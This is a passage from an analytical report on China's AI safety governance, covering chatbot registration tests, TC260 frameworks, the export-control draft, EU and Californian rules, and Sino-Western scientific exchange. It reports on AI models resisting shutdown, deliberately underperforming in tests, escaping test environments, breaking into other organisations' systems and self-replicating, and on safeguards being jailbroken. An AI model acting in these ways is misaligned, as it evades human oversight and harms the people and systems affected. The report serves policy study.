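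By the same arithmetic, a chatbot could pass the tests while giving dangerous answers about biological weapons. The closest of the 31 risks is probably harm to other people's health, and the question bank needs only 20 questions on it. If a company wrote all 20 about pathogens, a test using a random half of a 2,000-question bank would include about ten of them. The chatbot could give dangerous answers to all ten and still pass, because the company is allowed 100 unacceptable answers in total. Some weapons questions might also appear in the refusal test as terrorism, but the chatbot can answer up to 15 of that test's 300 questions and still pass.

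In its 2024 document, TC260 told companies to pay attention to AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to the use of AI for writing malware or making biological and chemical weapons. It included no test for any of these risks.

### Is this safety or political control?

Critics argue that the Chinese state uses the word "safety" for political control, and the registration tests are good evidence for this. A question bank must include at least 50 questions on each risk in the "core socialist values" group, such as damage to the national image, but only 20 on harm to someone's health. Sheehan and Singer (2025) conclude in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* that control over politically sensitive content has been "the core driver" of China's binding AI rules so far. Such control can make a chatbot less safe in the ordinary sense, for instance if it withholds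 accurate information about an epidemic because the subject embarrasses officials.

Of the 31 risks in the tests, 23 are outside the "core socialist values" group, so the criticism is too broad if it means that the tests only enforce those values. Europe has similar rules against discrimination and leaking personal data. Companies must also employ people to write test questions, maintain filters and correct models. The CAC could ask for 200 questions on pathogens and cyberattacks without a new law.

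But practice in controlling political content has not reliably made models harder to misuse. DeepSeek must meet these requirements because it runs a public chatbot in China, yet V4 Pro's safeguards failed under FAR.AI's attacks. A filtered service can pass a test made of questions the company wrote itself and still fail against an attacker who keeps changing the prompt until something works, because the company's test is much easier.

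The charge that China regulates AI for political control is therefore mostly right about the binding rules. It is much less convincing about the concerns of Chinese officials and their advisers, because they have given catastrophic risks more attention in their guidance each year.

### Severe risks in the TC260 frameworks

TC260 has published an AI Safety Governance Framework every September since 2024, under the CAC's guidance. None of the three versions binds companies. Sheehan and Singer compare the second version to the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards institute.

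| Version | Severe misuse | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (2024) | Includes help with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons among many other risks | Does not rule out that future AI could acquire resources, copy itself and seek power |
| 2.0 (2025) | Warns that terrorists could obtain weapons knowledge through AI; proposes excluding such material from training data | Adds a possible sudden "leap" in intelligence; proposes circuit breakers and final human authority over decisions |
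| 3.0 (2026) | Adds AI agents that carry out cyberattacks on their own initiative | Describes models that have already resisted shutdown and deceived their testers |

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) treats some forms of loss of control as already happening, whereas the first two versions treated it mainly as a future possibility. It describes models that disabled shutdown scripts, deliberately did worse in tests to hide their abilities, or escaped from test environments into real systems. TC260 names no companies and cites only industry reports, but the last example resembles the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents that summer. Foreign incidents have evidently influenced Chinese guidance within months.

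The preface to version 3.0 goes further, saying that AI already shows a "self-accelerating" tendency, as models learn, optimise and recursively improve themselves. It says people should be alert to whether the technology will outrun "human foresight and control". Recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI, is also a central concern of American developers. TC260 does not say when a company should stop such work.

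On open-weight models, version 2.0 did little more than recommend stronger assessment of how flaws spread from them. Version 3.0 explains more clearly that users can remove a model's safeguards and that the developer cannot repair every copy. It is just as critical of closed models, because outsiders cannot easily audit their safety rules. It also counts foreign export controls among the safety risks, because they can cut off supplies of chips and software. *Anquan* (safety or security) can therefore still cover risks unrelated to dangerous capabilities.

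Some of the wording comes from China's own leadership. President Xi said in July 2026 that AI should "always remain under human control". TC260 used almost the same phrase in version 3.0 in September, and the commerce ministry repeated it in October when it explained its export proposal. Judging by the wording, the immediate source of this principle in Chinese rules is Xi rather than a Western safety framework, though foreign ideas may have influenced him and his advisers.

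The frameworks can become binding indirectly, through technical standards. Four months after version 1.0, TC260 published a draft list of the standards needed to implement it, and several standards on labelling AI-generated content were in force by October 2025, according to Sheehan and Singer. Ten days after version 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help write a standard for grading AI risks by a system's intelligence, its use and its scale. Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn such guidance into rules faster than the United States would. So far, however, the parts that have become binding concern labelling, which again regulates content. A binding test for dangerous capabilities would be much stronger evidence that the frameworks change what developers do.

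That may happen first with AI agents. In May 2026 the CAC and other agencies issued guidelines for agents that, The Straits Times reports, require developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour. Under the guidelines, users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. The listed risks include "operational loss of control". A developer could apply the guidelines to a mundane failure, such as an agent deleting the wrong files, but being able to interrupt an agent would also matter in a more serious case.

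### Government testing and a planned law

State-affiliated bodies also run voluntary tests. The best known is CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, which offered safety and security assessments with certificates in the summer of 2026. A certificate helps a company win customers, but a company that expects to fail can skip the test. Outsiders also can learn little from a certificate alone about how close a model came to failing or whether the testers looked for severe risks.

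Another institute under the same ministry is building a safety benchmark, a standard set of tests for comparing models. In July 2026 it was recruiting companies and experts to help, arguing that existing frameworks could not meet the complex needs of safety governance (Chen, 2026, *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*). The benchmark has six dimensions: content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness. It covers 31 risks in five categories, the same numbers as TC260's 2024 document, so the institute very probably started from that list. The institute plans automated stress tests and jailbreaking attempts, which could be much harder to pass than a company's own questions. But better testing of the same 31 risks would still leave most dangerous capabilities unexamined.

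A general AI law could fill this gap. On 3 November 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, said China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported. If "whole life cycle" includes training and internal use, such standards would cover the activities that the 2023 measures leave out. A developer might then have to test a model before its own staff use it, not only before releasing it to the public.

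There are reasons not to expect this soon. The State Council, China's cabinet, listed a draft AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, but no such law followed. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law that took effect in January 2026 called for better monitoring of AI risks but did not list tests for developers to run. The November announcement is a statement of intent, with no published thresholds or penalties.

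### Announcement No. 48

The most concrete recent step is MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), known in English as Announcement No. 48, which the commerce and science ministries published on 16 October 2026. It proposes adding 40 technologies to China's list of banned and restricted exports. Of these, 23 are in AI, 12 in solar power and five in biomedicine. Companies may not export banned technologies and need a licence to export restricted ones.

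The thresholds are in an annex, which Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026) goes through item by item. The commerce ministry's spokesperson described the two entries on hacking the same day.

| Technology | Proposed treatment | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| The most advanced AI models | Restricted | Training with at least 10^26 computing operations, or at least two trillion parameters, or a place in the world's top ten on public evaluations |
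| Advanced agents | Restricted | Splitting a task into at least 20 steps, running at least 60 agents together, using at least 200 tools |
| Technology for large computing clusters | Restricted | More than 10,000 AI chips |
| AI-assisted discovery of software flaws | Restricted | Not stated in the spokesperson's summary |
| AI that generates and mutates malicious code | Prohibited | Not stated in the spokesperson's summary |
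| Models trained on China's "core data" and offered as a service | Prohibited | Any use of such data |

South Korea's AI Basic Act and California's law on frontier developers also use 10^26 operations, so the Chinese drafters probably took the number from abroad. Those laws use it to help determine which developers have safety duties, while the Chinese draft uses it to help determine which models need permission to be exported.

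The computing limit may cover few models by itself. By the rule of thumb applied above to the South Korean limit, training DeepSeek's V3 took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations (37 billion parameters in use and 14.8 trillion tokens), about a thirtieth of the limit. The top-ten rule is likely to matter more, since Chinese developers are good at getting strong results from limited computing. It is also less stable, because a model in ninth place could leave the restricted category a month later if two rivals released better ones, much as DeepSeek's own risk tiers change with the competition. The ministry has not said which current models it would restrict.

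How a company offers its model abroad matters as much as how powerful the model is.

| Way of reaching foreign users | Proposed treatment of a restricted model | Developer's control afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Online access through a website, an app or an API (a connection for other software) | Outside the controls | High |
| Small versions running on users' devices | Outside the controls | Low |
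| Installation on the company's own cloud abroad | Licence, which may be automatic | High |
| New open-weight release | Automatic licence, with almost immediate approval | None |
| Installation on a foreign customer's servers | Licence | Depends on the contract |

The draft also exempts technology that is already public through open-source release or academic papers. The next model a company publishes would still need the automatic licence, which a prohibited technology presumably could not get. A developer that wants to publish a model with strong hacking skills therefore has some reason to weaken those skills, in case officials classify the model as a malware generator.

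The licensing rules are only proposals, but since the day they were published, companies have had to register with the commerce ministry before they transfer or license any of the listed technologies abroad. This duty applies until the final list is in force. Registration is not a licence and mainly requires details of the company, the recipient, the destination, the technology and its purpose, and the expected price.

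DeepSeek and MiniMax were the first companies reported to have registered. On 22 October, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster said that both had registered and gone ahead with open-source release and overseas licensing, according to Yicai's *DeepSeek、MiniMax已完成开源和海外授权使用* (2026). The next day, MiniMax told the Hong Kong stock exchange that its registration covered some recently released models and some it expected to release, Yicai reported.

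The public comment period closed on 15 November. No final list is known to have appeared by early December, and the ministries have not said how the comments might change the thresholds. The temporary registration continues, with no end date.

### Is the export proposal a safety measure?

The commerce ministry says it is, at least in part. It argues that attackers could use AI-written malware against critical infrastructure, and that such tools would endanger everyone if terrorists or other hostile groups obtained them. Both hacking items fit that explanation, as does the exemption for online services, where the developer keeps control of the model.

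The draft's treatment of open weights is harder to explain on safety grounds. A company would need a licence to install a restricted model on one foreign bank's servers, where a contract could limit its use. If it published the same weights for anyone to download, it would get a licence automatically. The lightest procedure would apply to the only form of release that nobody can reverse. This makes more sense as industrial policy, since Beijing wants to keep the influence that comes with popular open models while monitoring private transfers of Chinese know-how.

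The ministry does not name safety test results among the main items it collects for registration, and MiniMax could register models before releasing them. The same export-control list would also restrict solar manufacturing and AI chip design. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), published by the state-run Global Times, quotes analysts who gave preventing the outflow of core technologies as one reason for such updates.

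The proposal could still become important for safety, because it would give officials a procedure they have lacked. *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (Thorbecke, The Straits Times, 2026) argues that Beijing is making clear that it can close off the flow of models, though it is not doing so. If the ministry stopped granting licences automatically, it could hold back a model's weights for months, longer than the two weeks Z.ai chose to wait with GLM-5.3. It could do so because a model was dangerous or because it wanted to keep a good model from foreign competitors, and developers would learn which reason applied only if the ministry published it.

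One idea in the officials' July talks with AI companies was to restrict foreign access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The October draft is much milder and does not restrict online access.

### Using the emergency system

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* proposes a more direct way to make developers test for severe risks. The proposal would extend the 2023 measures within the system China already uses for floods, epidemics and industrial accidents. That system has four phases: prevention and preparation, monitoring and early warning, response, and recovery.

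A safety framework fits the first two phases fairly well. Companies would test models during prevention, and a result above a threshold would act like an early warning that obliges the company to add safeguards or tell the authorities. Chinese officials and large companies already write emergency plans, so they would not have to learn a foreign procedure. The idea also agrees with current policy, since version 3.0 of TC260's framework calls for risk warning and emergency response systems to keep AI under human control.

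The main difficulty is that emergency management usually grades events by the damage they do. For example, China puts an industrial accident in its most serious class if it kills 30 or more people. A safety framework is supposed to take effect before anyone is hurt, when a test shows that a model could cause such harm. If officials waited for visible damage, as they usually do, they would respond too late to an open-weight model. The proposal would therefore need capability thresholds that count as warnings in themselves. Shanghai AI Laboratory's yellow and red lines are an obvious starting point.

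A legal duty to test would also need good tests and people able to run them. Sheehan and Singer judged in 2025 that China's system for evaluating severe AI risks lagged behind that of the United States. Such a duty could speed up that system's development, but at first it might also produce many reports that satisfy officials without measuring much.

Extending the 2023 measures would carry over their limits unless legislators changed the scope. A requirement tied to public services in China would not cover a model that a company used only internally or released only abroad. If test results went only to the authorities, foreign governments and users of the weights would not know them, even though an accident with an open-weight model could easily happen outside China.

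## Does the wish to sell abroad change what developers do?

Foreign rules have changed what some Chinese developers publish, mainly about training data and privacy. Four of them have released the training-data summaries that EU law requires, and DeepSeek's December 2026 risk policy shows signs of European influence. There is no public sign that a Chinese developer has tested or held back a model because a foreign customer asked. Many foreign users chose Chinese models because they were cheap or could be run on the users' own machines.

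### The Brussels Effect

In 2012 the legal scholar Anu Bradford described how companies come to follow EU rules outside the EU without any treaty, and called this the Brussels Effect. A company that sells in the EU has to follow EU rules there. If making a separate version of its product for the rest of the world would cost more than it saves, the company applies those rules everywhere. Bradford set out five conditions for this to happen.

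| Condition | Meaning | Does it hold for AI models? |
|---|---|---|
| Market size | Leaving the market would cost more than complying | Yes for companies with large European customers; much less for those that give their models away |
| Regulatory capacity | Officials can detect and punish violations | Partly; the EU has had the powers since August 2026, but few staff |
| Strict standards | The rules demand more than other countries' rules | Yes, since few other countries have binding rules on severe risks |
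| Inelastic targets | Companies cannot escape the rules by moving | Partly; users stay in Europe, but can download a model from anywhere |
| Non-divisibility | Separate versions for separate markets cost too much | Yes for training and testing; no for filters, apps and licences |

Open weights weaken the first condition most. A carmaker that ignores European rules loses its European sales, but DeepSeek earns nothing directly when a European company downloads V4, so it would lose little revenue if it had to stop offering the download. It would still lose some influence, and perhaps some future customers for its online service.

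The last condition is more favourable, because training is so expensive that developers usually make one model for the whole world. If a company tests whether that model can help someone make biological weapons to satisfy European officials, the result is just as valid in Brazil. Testing is therefore more likely to spread this way than filters, which a company can switch on in one country and off in another. But a developer can also try to exclude Europe, as Tencent did with several of its earlier Hunyuan models, whose licences did not cover the EU, Britain or South Korea.

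### What the EU requires

The EU's AI Act applies to foreign companies that supply the European market, as 高 explains in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026). Offering a model for direct download counts as supplying it. Every provider of a general-purpose model must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Open-source models are exempt from some of the other paperwork but, according to a legal commentary on Huxiu, lose this exemption if they pose "systemic risk". The provider must then evaluate the model, including by attacking it, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

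The act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. The European Commission can also designate a model on other grounds, such as its size or number of users, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. The Huxiu commentary misleadingly equates the threshold with about 70 billion parameters. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion parameters in total, but by the rule of thumb used above, its training used only about a third of the threshold amount of computing.

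The EU also has a voluntary code of practice that companies can sign to show they are complying. Signatories to its safety chapter, which covers only models with systemic risk, commit to writing a framework with risk tiers, testing their models against it and reporting to the Commission's AI Office. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories in September 2026, and xAI had signed only the safety chapter. No leading Chinese developer was on the list, nor were G42, Naver, LG AI Research or Sarvam.

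A company can decline to sign the EU's code of practice without breaking the law, because it can comply in other ways. Meta did not sign either. Signing is weak evidence of good practice, since Mistral signed and still came last in the Future of Life Institute's index.

The Huxiu commentary suggests why Chinese companies might hesitate, although it discusses a separate EU code on labelling AI-generated content. The only Chinese signatory the European Commission named was the computer maker Lenovo. The commentary argues that a company that signed the code and promoted its open models in Europe might provoke Beijing into restricting exports of model weights. That fear was reasonable in August 2026, but the draft controls Beijing published in October would automatically license most open releases.

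Since 2 August 2026 the EU's AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order their withdrawal and impose fines. The unit that does this work had 36 people, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for providers of models with systemic risk (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Euractiv reports that officials asked how companies protect their models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor use after release (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*).

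The commissioner in charge, Henna Virkkunen, did not say who had received these questions. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, names only OpenAI and Anthropic, both American companies. They were an obvious place to start, because their agents had broken into other organisations' systems that summer. Nobody will know whether the office can get answers from a Chinese developer until it asks one similar questions.

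### What Chinese developers have published for Europe

The office has asked more companies about training data and copyright. Virkkunen said it had contacted developers that had not published the required summary. The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) in Dublin has tracked these summaries since before enforcement began. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (7 August 2026) reported only one from a Chinese developer, MiniMax. By December, AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency* listed eight from four Chinese developers: MiniMax, Tencent, ByteDance and DeepSeek.

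The AI Office sent its letters between the two counts, so they may well have caused some of the increase. However, AIAL's total also rose from 39 to 80. AIAL had complained that summaries were very hard to find, so some of the additions may be older documents it had missed. DeepSeek, for example, had published documentation for V4 in April.

The Chinese summaries are roughly as good as the American ones. AIAL gave MiniMax and Tencent a C+ for transparency, the same grade as OpenAI, while most of Anthropic's summaries got a C and DeepSeek's got a D+. Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai do not appear in the tracker, even on its list of missing summaries, so it does not show whether they have complied. The summaries mostly help copyright holders. A summary could in principle show whether a developer had removed dangerous biology from its training data, but most are too vague.

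DeepSeek (2026) evidently wrote its V4 documentation with the EU in mind. It calls V4 a "general-purpose AI model", the AI Act's term, and several headings match those in the form that the EU offers with the code of practice. The documentation covers the model's design, licence and data, but includes no safety test results. It also omits how much computing power DeepSeek used, so outsiders cannot tell whether V4 has crossed the threshold for systemic risk.

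DeepSeek titled this document "Model Card". Another like it would keep the company's December promise about model cards without revealing anything about severe risks.

DeepSeek's December risk policy is the best evidence that European rules have influenced a Chinese developer's approach to severe risks. It uses the AI Act's term, "systemic risks", and covers almost exactly the four that the EU's code requires signatories to consider: cyber offence, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The code also calls for risk tiers, a safety margin and, where necessary, a published summary of the framework, and DeepSeek has provided all three.

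The list of risks alone would be weak evidence of European influence, because DeepSeek refers to Shanghai AI Laboratory's framework, which covers similar risks. European ideas may also have reached DeepSeek through Chinese researchers who had read the code. Still, the shared terminology and structure make some European influence likely, and the timing is consistent with it, since the policy appeared four months after the AI Office gained its power to fine. If DeepSeek wrote the policy partly for Europe, the Brussels Effect worked much as Bradford described, because the policy applies to models that DeepSeek releases worldwide.

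### California's SB 53

California's law on frontier developers, SB 53, has applied since January 2026 and does not exempt foreign companies. But it probably covers few Chinese developers, because its computing threshold is ten times the EU's and its main duties apply only to large companies.

| | EU AI Act | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Computing threshold | 10^25 operations, or a Commission decision | 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning |
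| Revenue threshold | None | $500 million a year for the main duties |
| Training data DeepSeek V4 Pro would need to reach the computing threshold | About 34 trillion tokens | About 340 trillion tokens |
| Main duties | Evaluate the model, reduce risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | Publish and follow a safety framework, report on new models and serious incidents |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation |

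The token figures come from the same rule of thumb as before, applied to the 49 billion parameters that V4 Pro uses at a time. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, so V4 Pro could plausibly be near the European threshold but is almost certainly far below the Californian one.

Z.ai would also have fallen below the revenue threshold. It reported 2024 revenue of about 312 million yuan ($43 million) in its stock-market prospectus, so its sales would have had to grow more than elevenfold in a year for the main duties to apply in 2026.

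Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are the Chinese companies most likely to fall under the law, but they have not disclosed enough about their computing to show whether they do. All three easily pass the revenue test, and their offices in California would make it easier for the state to collect a fine. A fine of $1 million would matter little to any of them. The risk of losing American customers after a public court case might deter them more.

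### Bans on Chinese models

Governments began restricting DeepSeek within days of R1's success in January 2025. *DeepSeek One Year Later* (Christakis and Raj, 2026) lists bans on official devices in Australia, Belgium, the Czech Republic, Taiwan and elsewhere, and in many American agencies and states. Officials mainly feared that users' data would go to China, where the government could demand it, and the Netherlands cited espionage.

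Such bans give DeepSeek almost no reason to test for severe risks, because a good result would not lift them. The company could fix some of the faults officials named. Virginia's order, for instance, cited code that could send login details to the state-owned company China Mobile, and missing encryption on some Apple devices. But DeepSeek would still be subject to Chinese law.

The US Department of Energy banned DeepSeek's downloadable weights, although a model running on the department's own computers need not send data to China. It banned them because of who made them, regardless of how a particular model might perform in tests. The department had some reason for caution, since the weights could have security flaws of their own. India's finance ministry was more even-handed and told its staff to avoid both ChatGPT and DeepSeek on office devices.

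Privacy regulators gave DeepSeek a chance to regain market access. Italy blocked the service on 30 January 2025 after the company claimed that EU privacy law did not apply to it. DeepSeek later revised its privacy policy, but it did not appoint the representative that EU law requires until May, a week after a Greek order to do so. The Italian ban was still in force a year after it began.

In South Korea, DeepSeek admitted within days that it had overlooked local law. It withdrew its app in February, let users keep their prompts out of training, blocked certain data transfers and resumed service on 28 April. Christakis and Raj attribute the difference from Europe to the Korean regulator's record of tough enforcement and perhaps to the value of the Korean market. They add that DeepSeek had fewer than 200 employees and was dealing with a dozen regulators at once, so overload may explain some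 of the delay in Europe.

The Korean case shows that DeepSeek will change a product when a regulator can keep it off the market, names specific faults and lets the product return once they are fixed. The case also shows the limits of the Brussels Effect. In January 2026 DeepSeek still did not let European users keep their prompts out of training, an option it gave Koreans, because a privacy setting is easy to offer in one country only.

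No government is known to have made access for a Chinese model depend on tests for severe risks in this way. The EU may be moving closer to doing so. *Η ΕΕ δοκιμάζει κινεζικά μοντέλα AI* (Amprazis, 2026) reports that the EU's cybersecurity agency and its Joint Research Centre have begun testing Chinese open-weight models. If officials used the results to decide which models their colleagues may run, developers would gain something by making their models safer.

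### Investors

Z.ai listed in Hong Kong on 8 January 2026. A company that sells shares there must warn investors about anything that could seriously damage its business, and Z.ai's prospectus disclosed, for example, that the United States had put it on a trade blacklist. But misuse of a model belongs in a prospectus mainly because it could cost investors money through lawsuits, fines or lost customers. The listing rules do not require a company to say whether its model could help a novice make a pathogen, or what test result would make it delay a release.

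The listing did not visibly improve Z.ai's disclosures on severe risks. The Future of Life Institute lowered the company's grade from D in winter 2025 to D- in summer 2026. In August, Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3. The listing may have contributed, since a listed company has more to lose from a scandal, but no public evidence connects the delay to shareholders. Investors also want sales to grow, which is a reason to release models quickly.

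Stock-exchange rules can lead developers to disclose information quickly when a safety issue also affects sales, as MiniMax did in its October notice about its export registration. If a bad test result delayed an important model, a listed developer might have to tell investors about that too.

### What foreign customers want

Toyota and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries barred their employees from using DeepSeek, mostly over data security. *Fears grow over companies’ use of cheaper, potentially dangerous Chinese AI* (Hodge, 2026) reports that regulators worry other companies may be taking on risk unwittingly, sometimes through open-source software that relies on Chinese models. A company that does not know where its model came from is unlikely to have asked the developer for test results.

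Even careful customers care more about some risks than others. A bank would suffer directly if an attacker hijacked its AI agent, so it has good reason to ask how well a model resists hijacking. It would bear almost none of the harm if the same model helped a stranger make a biological weapon. Commercial demand is therefore likely to improve privacy, reliability and resistance to hijacking well before it leads to tests for biological risks. GLM-5.2 fits this pattern because it did better on hijacking than on biological risks, but a single model is weak evidence.

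Low prices also attract foreign customers, which weakens the commercial incentive to adopt safety practices. The Huxiu commentary says that the software company Lindy cut the cost of running its models by about 95% when it moved from Claude to DeepSeek V4. An Estonian company, Floxy, saved about 92% by moving to V3. Siemens is building Alibaba's Qwen models into its industrial software. A more careful developer competing on safety alone would have to persuade such customers to give up very large savings.

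DeepSeek's global reach also shows that a developer can grow without meeting Western demands. Christakis and Raj cite Microsoft's estimates that DeepSeek had 89% of the market in China, 56% in Belarus and 43% in Russia, but little in Europe and North America. Leading American services are not officially available in Belarus or Russia, so these figures don't show that users there care less about safety. DeepSeek's shares of 11% to 18% in several African countries are better evidence that a cheap or free model can attract users who have a choice.

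European companies have another reason to choose open weights. When US export controls led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 in June 2026, customers learned that they could suddenly lose access to a foreign model. Nobody else can switch off a model that a company runs on its own hardware, so customers who want this independence are asking the developer to give up the ability to withdraw a model that proves dangerous.

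They could still insist on thorough tests before release without losing any independence. The AI Act gives some help with this to companies that build on other developers' models. As 高 describes, these companies can now complain to the AI Office if a supplier's documentation or cybersecurity falls short.

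## How much comes from scientific exchange, and how much from copying rivals?

Scientific exchange accounts for much of what Chinese research institutes do about severe risks. Copying rivals explains the form of some company documents, but less of what companies test. Many of the foreign ideas that reach Chinese developers pass through one Beijing consultancy, Concordia AI. Few of the scientists in these exchanges have a say in when a company releases a model. Observers at the 2026 World AI Conference found that Chinese laboratories mostly treated safety as compliance with government rules.

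Exchange and imitation can produce similar documents, but their results tend to differ when a practice doesn't fit the developer adopting it. Vetting users, as Anthropic does for a dangerous model, is useless once anyone can download the weights. A developer that understands why Anthropic vets users will see this and look for a substitute, while one that only wants to resemble Anthropic may announce vetting anyway.

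### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The best-known meetings between senior Chinese and Western scientists on severe risks are the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists four, in Oxford in 2023, Beijing and Venice in 2024, and Shanghai in July 2025. One of the main conveners is Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, the only person in China to have won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize.

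The statements from these meetings became more specific. At Oxford the participants called for coordinated global action on safety research and governance. In Beijing they proposed red lines that no AI system should cross. In Venice they turned to developers, who would need a "safety assurance framework" under IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024). Under the main provision, described in Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, a developer must show its own country's authorities that its systems will not cross red lines such as those from Beijing. The scientists also suggested that governments could make market access depend on meeting global standards. This approach resembles the if-then commitments in Western safety frameworks, except that a government checks the result.

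By the Shanghai meeting, the participants were warning that some existing systems were already able and inclined to undermine their creators' safety measures, Concordia AI reported. They had previously described the danger as lying mainly in the future. The signatories included Yao, the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, the British-born Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and researchers from Shanghai AI Laboratory.

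A scientist's signature does not bind a company in China or the United States. At least two signatories had ties to developers. Zhu Yibo co-founded the Chinese start-up StepFun, and Dan Hendrycks advises xAI. By signing, both endorsed a call for developers to give assurances of safety. But StepFun was not among the 22 companies listed that month under China's domestic safety pledge, and xAI later failed the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index.

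It is also hard to know how many minds the dialogues changed, because people who already worry about AI are the most likely to attend. Singer, Elmgren and Guest found in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (2025) that some Chinese experts had been concerned about catastrophic risks since at least the late 2010s. In 2021 a government advisory body chaired by Xue Lan, a Tsinghua policy scholar who later signed three of the four IDAIS statements, called for AI to remain under human control at all times. That was two years before the first Western safety framework and five years before President Xi used nearly the same words. The dialogues therefore did not introduce the basic concern to China, but more plausibly helped turn it into testable red lines.

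### From a Western method to a Chinese test

Tests of whether a model can copy itself are the clearest example of a method that spread to China. In March 2024, Google DeepMind researchers published *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, which included tests of the skills a model would need to spread to other computers. That December, Pan, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai published *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*. They said they followed the methodology of OpenAI and Google, both of which had reported the lowest level of self-replication risk for their own models.

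The Fudan team reached a different conclusion after testing two open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. It reported that Llama made a separate working copy of itself in 50% of trials and Qwen in 90%. The test was much easier than a real escape, because the researchers asked the models to copy themselves and gave them the tools. Still, the team had taken up a foreign method, applied it to other models and disputed the original reassuring conclusion. That is scientific exchange, since a group that was merely copying prestigious laboratories would have had little reason to contradict them.

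The link between the IDAIS red lines and Shanghai AI Laboratory's first technical report of July 2025 is less certain, though their subjects match closely.

| Red line from IDAIS-Beijing, March 2024 | Risk the laboratory tested in July 2025 |
|---|---|
| Copying or improving itself without human approval | Self-replication; AI research and development without human control |
| Seeking power | No separate test |
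| Helping to design weapons of mass destruction | Biological and chemical risks |
| Carrying out serious cyberattacks on its own | Cyber offence |
| Deceiving its creators | Strategic deception and scheming |
| None | Persuasion and manipulation; collusion between AI systems |

The laboratory also uses the term "red lines", and some of its researchers signed the Shanghai statement in the same month. But several Western developers had already published similar lists of dangers, so the match does not show which document the laboratory started from.

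Similar structure is even weaker evidence. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* appeared in February 2025, five months before the Shanghai framework, which has almost the same title. The Western paper covers risk identification, analysis and evaluation, treatment, and governance. The Shanghai framework has six stages because it separates analysis from evaluation and adds thresholds, and it calls treatment "mitigation". Both sequences are standard in risk management, on which international standards bodies have published guidance for decades, so the Chinese drafters could have arrived at their six stages without reading the Western paper.

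Shanghai AI Laboratory has since added questions of its own. In the February 2026 update, Liu and colleagues studied what they call "mis-evolution", in which an agent becomes less safe as it adds to its memory and tools. They also proposed and tested ways to reduce the risks they had measured. Although much of the laboratory's approach may have come from abroad, its results could now be useful to foreign researchers.

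### The international report and Concordia AI

The *International AI Safety Report*, which Bengio chairs, gives Chinese scientists a more regular role than the dialogues do. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences sat on the advisory panel for the first edition, in January 2025, and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the Chinese internet company Baidu, was a senior adviser. A year later, Tong and colleagues tested leading models for severe risks in *ForesightSafety Bench*, which lists Zeng last among its 21 authors. The report's ideas could have reached this Chinese evaluation through Zeng, although he was already warning about extinction in 2023, before the first edition.

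Advisers comment on the report, while a smaller group writes it. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI was on the writing team for the first edition and contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Concordia AI has become the main go-between for Chinese and foreign work on severe risks. It explains Chinese policy to foreigners in an English newsletter, advises companies and holds a forum at the World AI Conference each summer. Bengio and Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory, spoke at the forum in 2024 and returned in 2026 to discuss topics such as open weights and AI that improves itself.

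Concordia's November 2026 framework for open-weight models shows how this contact can bring foreign research to a Chinese developer's employees, and it is rare for each step to be on record. Tse and colleagues, three of whom work for Z.ai, cite the international report on how to identify risks and on the benefits of open weights. Ng gave them feedback. They also drew on discussions at two workshops, one in Paris and one in Shanghai, where Concordia's co-host was FAR.AI, the American non-profit that had broken through DeepSeek's safeguards that spring.

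The framework also passes the test of adaptation. Its contributors looked for procedures in the Shanghai framework that assume the developer keeps control of the model, such as monitoring users or withdrawing a release, and proposed replacements for open weights. For example, a capability should trigger concern at a lower level in an open-weight model, because the developer cannot add filters later. The contributors also consider "societal resilience", meaning how well a society could withstand the harm. Nobody could have produced this by copying an American company's policy, since the leading American policies assume a closed model.

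The framework's omission of loss of control from its list of risks is more doubtful, because a developer can switch off a model that it keeps on its own servers, but no one can switch off every downloaded copy. Its contributors argue that they left the risk out because there is no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it worse.

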